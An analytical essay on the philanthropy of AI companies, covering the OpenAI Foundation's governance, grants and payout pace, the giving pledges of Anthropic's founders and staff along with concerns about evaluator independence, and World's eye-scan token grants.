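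Delaware gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two directors, counting Kolter, served only on the charity's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, but both also joined the company's board. Quartz (2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market flotation. Seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. If nobody has left since October 2025, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards.

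Christiano's appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition. California's version calls for one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only the charity. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025 would have to leave the company's board. The two directors who serve only the charity both sit on its safety committee, and OpenAI recruited Christiano for his knowledge of AI risks. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation, had the most obvious experience of giving away money, but she was on both boards.

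It is a little hard to say whether this makes the Foundation an independent distributor. On paper, the Foundation has power over the company, and the company cannot appoint, remove or instruct the Foundation's directors. But the definition assumes that the giver and the distributor are different people. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants in the Bay Area, said the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

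Suppose a university asks the Foundation to pay for a study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers. The Foundation lists AI's effects on children among its priorities, so its directors have a good reason to approve the grant. As directors of the company, the same people know that the results could help someone suing it. They might well approve the study anyway, but if they rejected it, no outsider could tell whether they did so because the proposal was weak or because it threatened the company. California's memorandum deals with this conflict by requiring annual training on directors' duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

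### The 5% payout rule

The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the rule that makes American private foundations distribute at least 5% of their assets each year. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, and public charities, such as universities and hospitals, have no such minimum. Congress wanted the rule to stop donors from claiming a tax deduction and then leaving the money untouched. It covers only private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth also comes from a single company, so in that respect it looks much more like a private foundation.

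The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

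| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Minimum plan for the year from March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| One year's payout at 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Commitment with no end date | $25 billion | 15% |

A 5% payout would have been about 200 times what the Foundation gave in 2025. This comparison is unfair in some ways. The Foundation had only $14 million on hand at the start of the year, and it did not receive its new stake until late October. Even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet each year's minimum payout. The company's shares are also unlisted, so the Foundation could not sell some on a stock exchange, and their value is an estimate. Without the share rights, 5% comes to about $7 billion.

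These excuses will get weaker with time. Large private companies often arrange for shareholders to sell shares to new investors, the Foundation could give shares directly to other charities, and going public would make selling easier still. If the Foundation sold 5% of its shares every year for ten years, its stake would fall from 26% to about 16%, assuming the company issued no new shares. It could still keep control, because the power to appoint the company's directors comes with a special class of stock. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation keeps that power as long as it holds any of that stock.

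### Who received the community grants

The People-First AI Fund is the part of the Foundation's giving that comes closest to rule-based distribution. It offers money to small and medium-sized American nonprofits through an open call. OpenAI promised $50 million for it in July 2025. Applicants needed an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million, and OpenAI asked for projects that would improve understanding of AI, strengthen civic life or create economic opportunity.

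About 3,000 organisations applied to the People-First AI Fund, and 208 of them shared $40.5 million. About 7% of applicants were successful, and the average grant was about $195,000. Outside advisers reviewed the applications, but the board made the final decisions, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes several stages of human review that included external experts.

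One of the winners was a group of youth orchestras in Pittsburgh, which received $90,000, equal to a tenth of its annual budget. It proposed to explore an app that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the relevant passages of music. Its director had help from Adam Hertzman, a philanthropy consultant whose wife sits on the orchestras' board. He thought few small nonprofits had heard of the open call. An open call is fairer than choosing among organisations the managers already know, but it still favours nonprofits with access to expert help.

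The board distributed the remaining $9.5 million outside the open call. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) names six recipients, including Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs. If these six shared all the money, they received an average of about $1.6 million each, roughly eight times the open-call average. Another recipient, a rare-disease centre at Boston Children's Hospital, may be an excellent choice, but the hospital is far too big to have qualified for the open call.

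For 2026 the Foundation committed another $50 million and changed the priorities to community services, the arts and local journalism. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), applicants had to be based in the United States and not part of a larger institution. The Foundation expected to favour those with budgets between $1 million and $8 million, and strong applicants would show that their communities trusted them. Applications closed in July, and in October the Foundation named 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., with an average grant of about $307,000.

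Stokes and colleagues ask whether a scheme has formal, public criteria, and the fund does well on that question. It is much harder to judge whether the criteria determine who gets what. Anyone can check that a winner's budget is below $10 million, but "deep community trust" leaves much to reviewers' judgement. With 14 applicants for each grant in 2025, that judgement mattered more than the eligibility rules.

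It also seems odd for a charity meant to benefit all of humanity to limit its main open competition to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The Foundation's mission gives it no obvious reason to prefer a jazz workshop in Nashville to a clinic in Malawi, though a company that depends on American regulators and customers does have one. The restriction fits reputational targeting at least as well as it fits the mission, but it does not show that the directors were thinking of the company, since a new charity may sensibly start with places its staff know.

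### Who chose the priorities

The Foundation committed $25 billion at the time of the restructuring to its two largest priorities, health research and what it calls AI resilience, or reducing the risks from AI. The community fund came from an advisory commission that OpenAI had convened a few months earlier. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment, a health foundation. OpenAI also appointed Jack Oliver, a former co-chair of the ONE Campaign against poverty.

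The commission held forums around California to hear what people wanted. Besides the $50 million fund, it recommended more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests. Its recommendations were not binding, and it disbanded after delivering them. OpenAI adopted the fund but did much less about separation. The fund was equal to 0.2% of the $25 billion that the commission's forums had not allocated.

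In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) named the people who would run the Foundation's main programmes. Jacob Trefethen came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants, to head life sciences. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, took charge of work with civil society.

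Zaremba's job is the most awkward of the three. His programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on children, and it also pays for independent tests of AI models and for stronger industry standards. He probably understands the technical problems better than almost any professional grant-maker, but researchers who want funding from his programme may be testing products he helped create.

The Foundation awards its bigger grants without an open call like the community fund's. In August, Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* announced $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, an alliance of health organisations. That equals both years of the community fund combined. The coalition will start by using AI to find patients with hepatitis C who have dropped out of care, aiming to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The cause is a good one, because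 two-thirds of Americans with the disease have not received a very effective cure that has existed for over a decade.

In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. One project will measure how the body absorbs different molecules, so drug developers can predict failures sooner. Another will try to buy the regulatory files of abandoned drugs and publish them. Mahajan and Trefethen also explain which kinds of data they want to fund and why, so researchers can see whether their work might fit. Open datasets help OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI, so it is hard to see these grants as favours to the company.

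In these cases specialists were free to pick unusual projects that a legislature would probably never have considered. The same freedom allows priorities to change without much explanation. In a March update, Taylor promised "substantial resources" for helping people through changes to jobs and the economy. By October, none of the three priority programmes listed on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was about jobs. Makanju had written in August that the Foundation was still examining the subject, so it may yet spend heavily on it, and the company has separately proposed a public wealth fund. But people who lose their wages to AI cannot hold the Foundation to its March promise.

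### How quickly the money has moved

The Foundation has never said when it will finish spending the $25 billion. In March 2026 Taylor said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards the larger commitment. In August the Foundation reported that it was "well on [its] way", though its team was still small and it was advertising for someone to run its grant operations.

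In the eight months to early December, the Foundation approved $1 billion of commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The Foundation has met its target four months early if "invest" means approving grants, but is still short of it if the word means paying them. At this rate of approval, about $1.5 billion a year, it would take around 17 years to commit $25 billion, and longer in practice because some of the money goes to community grants and other things outside that commitment.

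There is a reasonable case for going slowly at first. To give away $8.35 billion a year, the Foundation would have to make a grant as large as the one to the Common Health Coalition every four or five days. A small staff could do that only by making very large grants to organisations that may not be ready for them, or by handing the money to other grant-makers. But in January Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the community grants "embarrassingly small" given OpenAI's resources.

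Delay would be easier to accept if the Foundation had published a schedule. For example, it could promise to distribute 1% of its assets in 2027 and raise the rate by one percentage point each year until it reached 5% in 2031. This would give it time to hire people while telling the public when to expect the money. Without a schedule, the directors can always find a good reason to wait another year, and wanting to keep the company's shares with friendly shareholders would give them an additional reason.

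### Subpoenas for some critics, a grant for another

More than 60 organisations belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to challenge the company's plans for its nonprofit. OpenAI has sent subpoenas, or legal demands for documents, to several critical nonprofits, including some coalition members, such as the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI wanted internal messages about their organising and funding, and was looking for links to Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is suing it for $134 billion. Ross, who had led OpenAI's own advisory process with other commissioners, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing".

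A company facing such a claim has some reason to find out whether the plaintiff is secretly funding its critics. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer even a reasonable subpoena, and the coalition's members saw the demands as intimidation. This isn't strictly patronage, because OpenAI did not withhold a benefit from anyone, but it may have much the same effect on a charity deciding whether to speak out. The charity can expect legal bills if it criticises OpenAI and might hope for a grant if it keeps quiet, and the same people oversee both the company sending the subpoenas and the Foundation approving the grants.

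Critics have also accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" over a $2 million programme of research into AI and mental health, which the company announced while facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. They said that small grants like these give researchers a conflict of interest and put off independent study of the harm. This seems a fair worry, because the company has a direct stake in what the researchers find. However, the money came from the business, not the Foundation, and the criticism applies much less to the Foundation's grant to an orchestra.

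The best evidence against patronage is a grant to one of the critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. In its first round, the community fund selected PICO for a $450,000 grant, more than twice the average. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those the law puts on all such charities. PICO plans to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more.

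Funding a critic could soften its criticism. PICO has shown little sign of this so far, although "give more" is a gentler demand than "give up control". Economists have looked for such effects in other companies' giving, but one grantee is too few to show whether OpenAI's grants have them. Knowing how the whole coalition fared would not help much either. If 30 of its members had applied in 2025 and the reviewers had ignored their politics, about two would have won grants at the overall success rate, and there would have been a 12% chance that none did. Finding no critics among the winners would therefore have been only weak evidence of bias.

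Most community grants are unrestricted, so winners can spend the money on rent, salaries or, where charity law allows it, a campaign against a data centre. The exceptions in 2026 were grants to organisations that pass the money on to smaller groups. The choice of AI product did not affect who won that year, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says grantees may use any tool they like or none. OpenAI could easily have made using ChatGPT a condition, and the Foundation deserves credit for not doing so.

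Applicants did have to show a genuine interest in exploring AI. This is a mild condition, and it benefits the whole industry more than OpenAI in particular. It could still discourage a charity that thinks its clients would be better off talking to a person. Applicants can also guess what might please OpenAI. The Pittsburgh orchestras mentioned in their application, without being asked, that they already used ChatGPT.

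Grants to newsrooms deserve more scrutiny than grants to orchestras, because newsrooms may have to report on the funder. The 2026 winners include Honolulu Civil Beat, a news site, and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 local outlets. A one-off grant gives the Foundation limited influence over them. Most of the winners were new to the fund, so editors had little reason to expect a renewal that they could lose by publishing a critical story. The hope of a much larger grant later could have more influence, and with $167 billion behind it, the Foundation can create that hope in thousands of organisations it has never funded.

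Howard and Bell, two of the most outspoken people in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's article, work for foundations that give money away, which may make it easier for them to criticise OpenAI. Fear has not silenced everyone else, since leaders of smaller charities, such as Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity and Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, also criticised OpenAI by name.

### The argument for tying the charity to the company

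Taylor defends the structure by arguing that as OpenAI becomes more valuable, the Foundation's stake gains value and the charity can give away more. The record so far supports him. The stake rose from roughly $130 billion at the time of the restructuring to about $140 billion two months later, an increase larger than a full year's payout at 5%. OpenAI executives have added that the company needs vast amounts of capital to keep advancing, and that the new structure lets it raise this money while the charity starts work at once.

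This is a good argument for the charity to own shares in the company, but not for the two to have the same directors. A foundation with a separate board would gain just as much from a 26% stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls a group of drug companies, including the makers of popular diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and uses the profits to fund research. Critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

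Owning so much of one company is also risky. If investors lose faith in AI, the Foundation could lose most of its money before it has given much away, probably when other donors are poorer too. Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify. The shared board makes this harder, because the company's directors may not want its largest charitable shareholder to start selling shares just before a stock market listing.

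The better argument for sharing a board is about safety. If advanced AI is as dangerous as OpenAI says, the most valuable thing the Foundation can do may be to stop the company from releasing a harmful model, and directors who know the company well are better placed to do that. Aguilar asked whether the Foundation was a real one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Its defenders could answer that a charity needs to be close to a company to control what the company does.

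But the stake also makes this job harder. If the Foundation delayed a model and the company's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, more than 30 times what it gave away in 2025. The attorneys general's conditions require the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but the directors may find it harder to ignore the hospitals and laboratories that would receive less money. Putting safety and grant-making in separate charities would reduce this conflict.

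### How California separated its insurers from their charities

California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when several nonprofit health insurers wanted to become for-profit companies. The state let them convert only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public. The deals created the California Endowment, the California Wellness Foundation and the California Health Care Foundation, each with a board separate from that of the company that had produced the money. The conversion of Blue Cross of California alone provided about $3 billion for two of them. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings are more than twenty times that amount, even after adjusting for inflation.

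Bell sees in those deals the principle that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, not to its founders or executives. The state could insist on separate boards because the insurers needed its consent to convert. Bonta and Jennings had similar leverage in October 2025. They used it mainly to keep the nonprofit in control of the company and protect its role in safety, and asked for only two directors who did not also serve the business.

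The state lost little by cutting the link between a health insurer and its charity, because nobody needed the charity's control to keep the insurer from building something dangerous. But cutting the link at OpenAI would have ended the nonprofit's power over the company, which many of the critics had fought to keep.

The Foundation could have both, however, if it kept control of the company and gave some of its shares to a new grant-maker with a separate board. Giving away shares worth $25 billion, the amount it has already committed, would take less than a fifth of its equity and leave it with about 21% of the company. The new trustees would probably know less about AI, and unless someone outside had a say in choosing them, they would be accountable to hardly anyone. But they could fund a study of ChatGPT's harms without also sitting on the board of the company that makes it. The attorneys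 general could have made such a transfer a condition of the restructuring, but they have already allowed the restructuring to proceed, so the Foundation's directors would probably have to choose to make the transfer themselves.

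## Anthropic: giving decided by founders and employees

Much of the giving promised at Anthropic is personal, whereas one board controls the OpenAI Foundation's money. Anthropic's seven founders and about half of its employees have pledged their own shares, and each can choose different causes. The company matches employees' gifts with more shares and has put others into its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the promised shares now have a market price, but hardly any of the money has a named recipient or a date.

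### What the founders and staff have promised

Each of Anthropic's founders has promised 80% of their personal stake in the company to philanthropic causes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, citing his worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). However, in its October filing with the US securities regulator, the company called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They are not legally binding, and the founders have not yet decided when to give or to whom.

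Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, that stake was worth about $21 billion. A founder who gave away 80% would donate 192 million shares, worth $16.8 billion, and keep $4.2 billion. The seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their pledges total about $118 billion.

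Fear of embarrassment is the main thing holding the founders to their pledge, and it probably has some force because they repeated the pledge to investors. They also seem to have been interested in giving for a long time. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charities could do the most good. But the pledge has no deadline, so a founder who has given nothing by 2040 could still say they intend to give.

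Employees have pledged less, but the company matches their gifts, giving three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes quotes TechCrunch's estimates of these amounts, which value the shares at $95 each. The table converts the estimates to the later price.

| Source of the shares | Value at $87.64 a share | Can the giver back out? | Recipients |
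|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $118 billion | Yes | Undecided |
| Employees | $21 billion | Not once a charity owns the shares | Each employee chooses |
| Company match | $49 billion | Anthropic filed the plan's terms with the regulator | Tied to employees' gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | Undecided |

Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for many of theirs.

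The match makes pledging attractive even to people only mildly interested in charity. Under the better terms, an employee who gives one share gives up $87.64 and sends about $351 to charity. If the company's matching shares also go into an account she advises, she directs four dollars for each dollar she gives up. She therefore gains if *v*, the value to her of directing a charitable dollar compared with owning one, is above 0.25. Newer employees need a *v* above 0.5. Tax relief lowers both thresholds.

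Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the company pays it in stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for this giving. The match may give employees the control over shareholders' money that Larks feared a chief executive would have, though it would spread that control among thousands of people. The founders' pledges don't raise this problem, because the founders would be giving away their own shares.

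### How a donor-advised fund works

Many of the employees' gifts will probably pass through donor-advised funds. Each fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor, that holds money until the donor suggests where to send it. Daffy is one sponsor that works with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). An employee could, for example, put 10,000 shares, worth $876,400, into such an account.

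1. She transfers the shares to the sponsor. The gift is irrevocable, so she cannot get them back even if she loses her job.
2. She can claim a tax deduction straight away, within limits that depend on her income, and she pays no tax on the rise in the shares' value.
3. The sponsor owns the shares. It will usually sell them and invest the proceeds, often in a fund she picks from a list.
4. Whenever she likes, she recommends a grant to a charity. The sponsor checks that the charity is eligible and nearly always agrees, though it can legally refuse.
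5. The sponsor pays the charity, in her name or anonymously.

US law sets no deadline for the fourth step. If she waits 20 years and the investments grow by 6% a year, the account will hold about $2.8 million. A charity might welcome the larger sum, but she will have had her tax deduction two decades before anyone else benefits. Sponsors point out that their accounts together pay out much more than the 5% a year required of private foundations, but that average can include accounts that pay nothing. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects the younger people working in AI to give more quickly than earlier donors did.

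The employee therefore keeps full control over timing and, in practice, nearly full control over recipients. She has less choice of method. For example, the account can't send cash directly to a laid-off clerk, because the law penalises grants to individuals, but it can fund GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. She can also ask a charity to spend a grant on a particular project, but tax penalties apply if she gets more than a trivial benefit in return.

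Donor-advised funds also give donors more privacy than private foundations do. A private foundation has to publish a list of its grants, while a donor-advised fund's sponsor publishes one list covering all its accounts and need not reveal which donor recommended which grant. Outsiders may therefore never find out which groups Anthropic's employees support, even after those groups have received billions of dollars.

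### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

The role of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to choose directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a special class of stock lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. That stock carries no right to profits, so the trust has no windfall to distribute. Choosing directors also doesn't give the trustees any say over what founders and employees do with their own shares.

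The trust could have some indirect influence on the Public Benefit Fund, because the trustees could in principle replace directors who refused to approve additions to it. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the IPO price of $83, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

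But the founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, through a jointly owned company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to Sataua, a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the group votes, so the 80% pledge will do little to weaken the founders' control.

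This matters for the $74 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, to which Larks's objection best applies. The founders together own a little under a tenth of the company. If directing a charitable dollar is worth 50 cents to them, they gain from the fund overall once they direct more than about a fifth of it. Anthropic has not announced who will run the fund, though it has promised more details in the coming months. It could let the trust, whose members at least own no shares in the company, appoint the fund's managers.

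### The company's own grants and credits

In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation to support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a toy programme run by the firefighters' union. These are sensible local charities, but gifts like these also earn a company goodwill in its home city during the month when many of its staff become millionaires. The grants alone don't show whether Anthropic was thinking of its reputation.

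Anthropic's other commitments are closer to its business. It has promised $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career fellows at nonprofits to help them use AI. The $10,000 grants to host organisations total $4 million at the minimum of 400 hosts, less than 3% of the budget. Much of the rest presumably pays the fellows. A small charity might welcome a free temporary worker, but that person's job is to get it using AI, and the free credits work only on Claude.

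Anthropic says its discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions have both a public benefit and "for-profit value", so it keeps them in its ordinary business instead of the Public Benefit Fund. Other AI companies could usefully make the same distinction when they add up their charitable giving.

The company also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending, separate from charity. The Public Benefit Fund's ban on lobbying and political giving covers only its Anthropic shares, so the company can still pay for both from its ordinary funds. Employees can also fund some lobbying indirectly, since a donor-advised fund can support charities that do a limited amount of it.

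Little is known about where the founders' money will go. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. Children would not have to support Anthropic to benefit, but the gift could be politically useful as well as generous, because the programme is named after a president whose White House has criticised effective altruism.

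### Are thousands of donors safer than one board?

A charity with many funders has less to fear from any one of them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on a single donor, and he expects midsize donors to play an outsize role. Alexander Berger, who heads the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sees "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches" and does not expect his own to dominate. Neither was discussing patronage, but the same reasoning applies to it. A board can punish a critic by canceling one grant, whereas thousands of employees would have to agree to do so, and many of them might admire the critic.

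Rival donors can protect a critic. For example, OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, and one of OpenAI's main competitors has now pledged $50 million to a fund there. A group that criticises the whole AI industry might find it harder to replace a lost grant with money from a rival donor.

Having many donors protects a charity more if they decide independently. Suppose ten Anthropic employees each supply a tenth of a charity's budget, and the charity publishes a damaging report about the company. If each donor decides separately and has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance that the charity loses all its funding is about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same adviser, the chance is 20%. Anthropic's employees work together, and many read the same research on where to give. They also tend to own shares they have not pledged, so a report that hurts the company costs them money.

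The argument also applies to only part of the giving. Giving at Anthropic is more dispersed than at the OpenAI Foundation, but the seven founders' pledges and the company's Public Benefit Fund still make up nearly three quarters of the $262 billion in the table. Each founder will direct nearly $17 billion. If half of the 5,300 employees Pollard counts have pledged, they will direct an average of about $26 million each, including the match.

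### Funding the people who check Anthropic

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is much more critical of donors with shared beliefs. Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism and the nonprofits that evaluate AI models. He argues that billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, and that the charities create evaluators that call themselves independent. Staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity backed by oil money funded the inspectors.

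Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also formed Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes much of the financial motive, but Bak-Coleman, who expected this sort of reply, says the public may still distrust the structure.

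The worry applies to a fairly small part of effective altruist giving. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, and charities that distribute malaria nets do not judge AI companies. But AI evaluation is a small field, so modest gifts could have a large effect on it. One percent of the employees' pledges and match would be about $700 million.

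Anthropic relies on some of these evaluators. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges praises this candour but thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

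These ties do not show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic, and people who understand the most advanced models are bound to know others who build them. But the existing conflict-of-interest rules leave gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A grant from an employee's donor-advised fund is harder to classify, because the money already legally belongs to the fund's sponsor and the evaluator may not know who recommended the grant.

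The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a longer set of rules. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluators work for the AI company at the time of the assessment. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), points out that METR could answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator was discussing a job there. He also objects that the rules let donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, the gap that matters most for gifts from Anthropic's staff. METR's own policy has a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

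*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic already pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Employees could set up such a pool without waiting for the company. They would recommend grants from their donor-advised funds to a common fund, and trustees with no shares in any AI company would choose which evaluators to support. Employees would give up their say over the recipients, which is a large part of what a donor-advised fund offers them.

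## World: free tokens in exchange for an eye scan

The money from OpenAI and Anthropic has so far gone to organisations, not to the public at large. World, a separate project that Sam Altman co-founded in 2019 as Worldcoin, has already given digital tokens to millions of people, who first had to let a machine scan their eyes. Its founders have linked it to a future basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and it is a rare working example of a private body designing a payment for all of humanity. It is not a windfall pledge, because the tokens carry no claim on the profits of OpenAI or any other AI company.

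### How a scan becomes a payment

To claim the tokens, a person installs World's app and visits an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person receives a World ID, a digital credential showing that its holder is human and has enrolled only once. The app then lets them claim WLD, the project's cryptocurrency.

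World launched the token on 24 July 2023 with a grant of 25 WLD per person. Fortune (2023) reported a price of about $2.76 that day, which made the grant worth about $69. The price peaked at $11.70 in March 2024, according to Value The Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions*, and Tokenomist, a price tracker, listed it at about 56 cents in the second half of 2026. At those prices, a person who had kept the first grant would have held about $290 worth of WLD at the peak and about $14 worth in late 2026.

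| Date | Price of one token | Value of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | $2.76 | $69.00 |
| March 2024 (peak) | $11.70 | $292.50 |
| Second half of 2026 | $0.556 | $13.90 |

World has also given more tokens to people who had already enrolled. Blockworks' *World’s killer consumer app might be UBI* calculated that the average user had received about 50 tokens, worth $50 when the article appeared and almost $600 at the token's peak price. An earlier basic income trial of Altman's paid $1,000 a month, so $50 is about a day and a half of that income. In total, World had given away tokens worth $1.61 billion, based on prices at roughly the time people received them. That is nearly 40 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025.

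### Paying in an asset the giver creates

The comparison with the OpenAI Foundation is too favorable to World, because World made the tokens itself at almost no cost. It did forgo the money it could have raised by selling them to investors. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported that the World Foundation, one of the bodies behind the project, raised about $52 million that way in July 2026. But selling all the tokens World gave away would very likely have pushed the price down.

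World capped the supply at 10 billion tokens for the first 15 years. It set aside 75% for what it calls the community, mainly users, 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% as a reserve. Users had a smaller share of the tokens that could trade at launch. Of a maximum of 143 million, 43 million were for users and 100 million for market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a token so that others can trade it.

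Investors and staff therefore hold 2.33 billion tokens, and grants to the public can make those tokens more valuable, because a currency is easier to sell when millions of people hold it than when only its creators do. Ownership can also become concentrated later, because anyone can buy tokens from the people who received them free. By March 2026 one listed company, Eightco Holdings, had 277 million tokens, the same number that 5.5 million average users had received.

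WLD has been a poor substitute for the AI company shares that Dennis and colleagues favour. It lost about 80% of its value between its launch and the second half of 2026, while investors were paying more and more for shares in AI companies. A dividend-paying share also gives its owner part of a company's profits even if nobody wants to buy it, whereas a WLD holder depends mainly on finding a buyer.

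The tokens could not fund a basic income on their own. If World divided the community's 7.5 billion tokens equally among 8 billion people, each person would get slightly less than one token, worth 52 cents at the 2026 price. After the first 15 years, token holders may be able to vote to create up to 1.5% more each year, according to TokenRadar. That would add 150 million tokens in the first year, or about one cent per person. Finxter's *Worldcoin*, an explanation of the project's white paper, says that a basic income would eventually need a separate source of money, such as a share of an AI lab's profits, and that nothing guarantees such a source.

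### Which countries, and how fast

In principle anyone could enrol, but World made grants only where local rules allowed them. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported that the grants excluded the United States at launch, and that World had blocked access to its description of the token in some countries. A poor person in San Francisco therefore could not claim the 25 tokens available to a poor person in Nairobi. The restriction had nothing to do with need, though it is hard to blame World for avoiding places where the grants might have been illegal.

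World had more freedom over where to put the Orbs. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, found them concentrated in outlying districts and places where many people on low incomes pass by. A charity trying to reach the poor might choose the same locations, but so might a company that wanted as many scans as possible for its money, since R$600 (about $100) is more tempting to someone short of cash. The locations alone are not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

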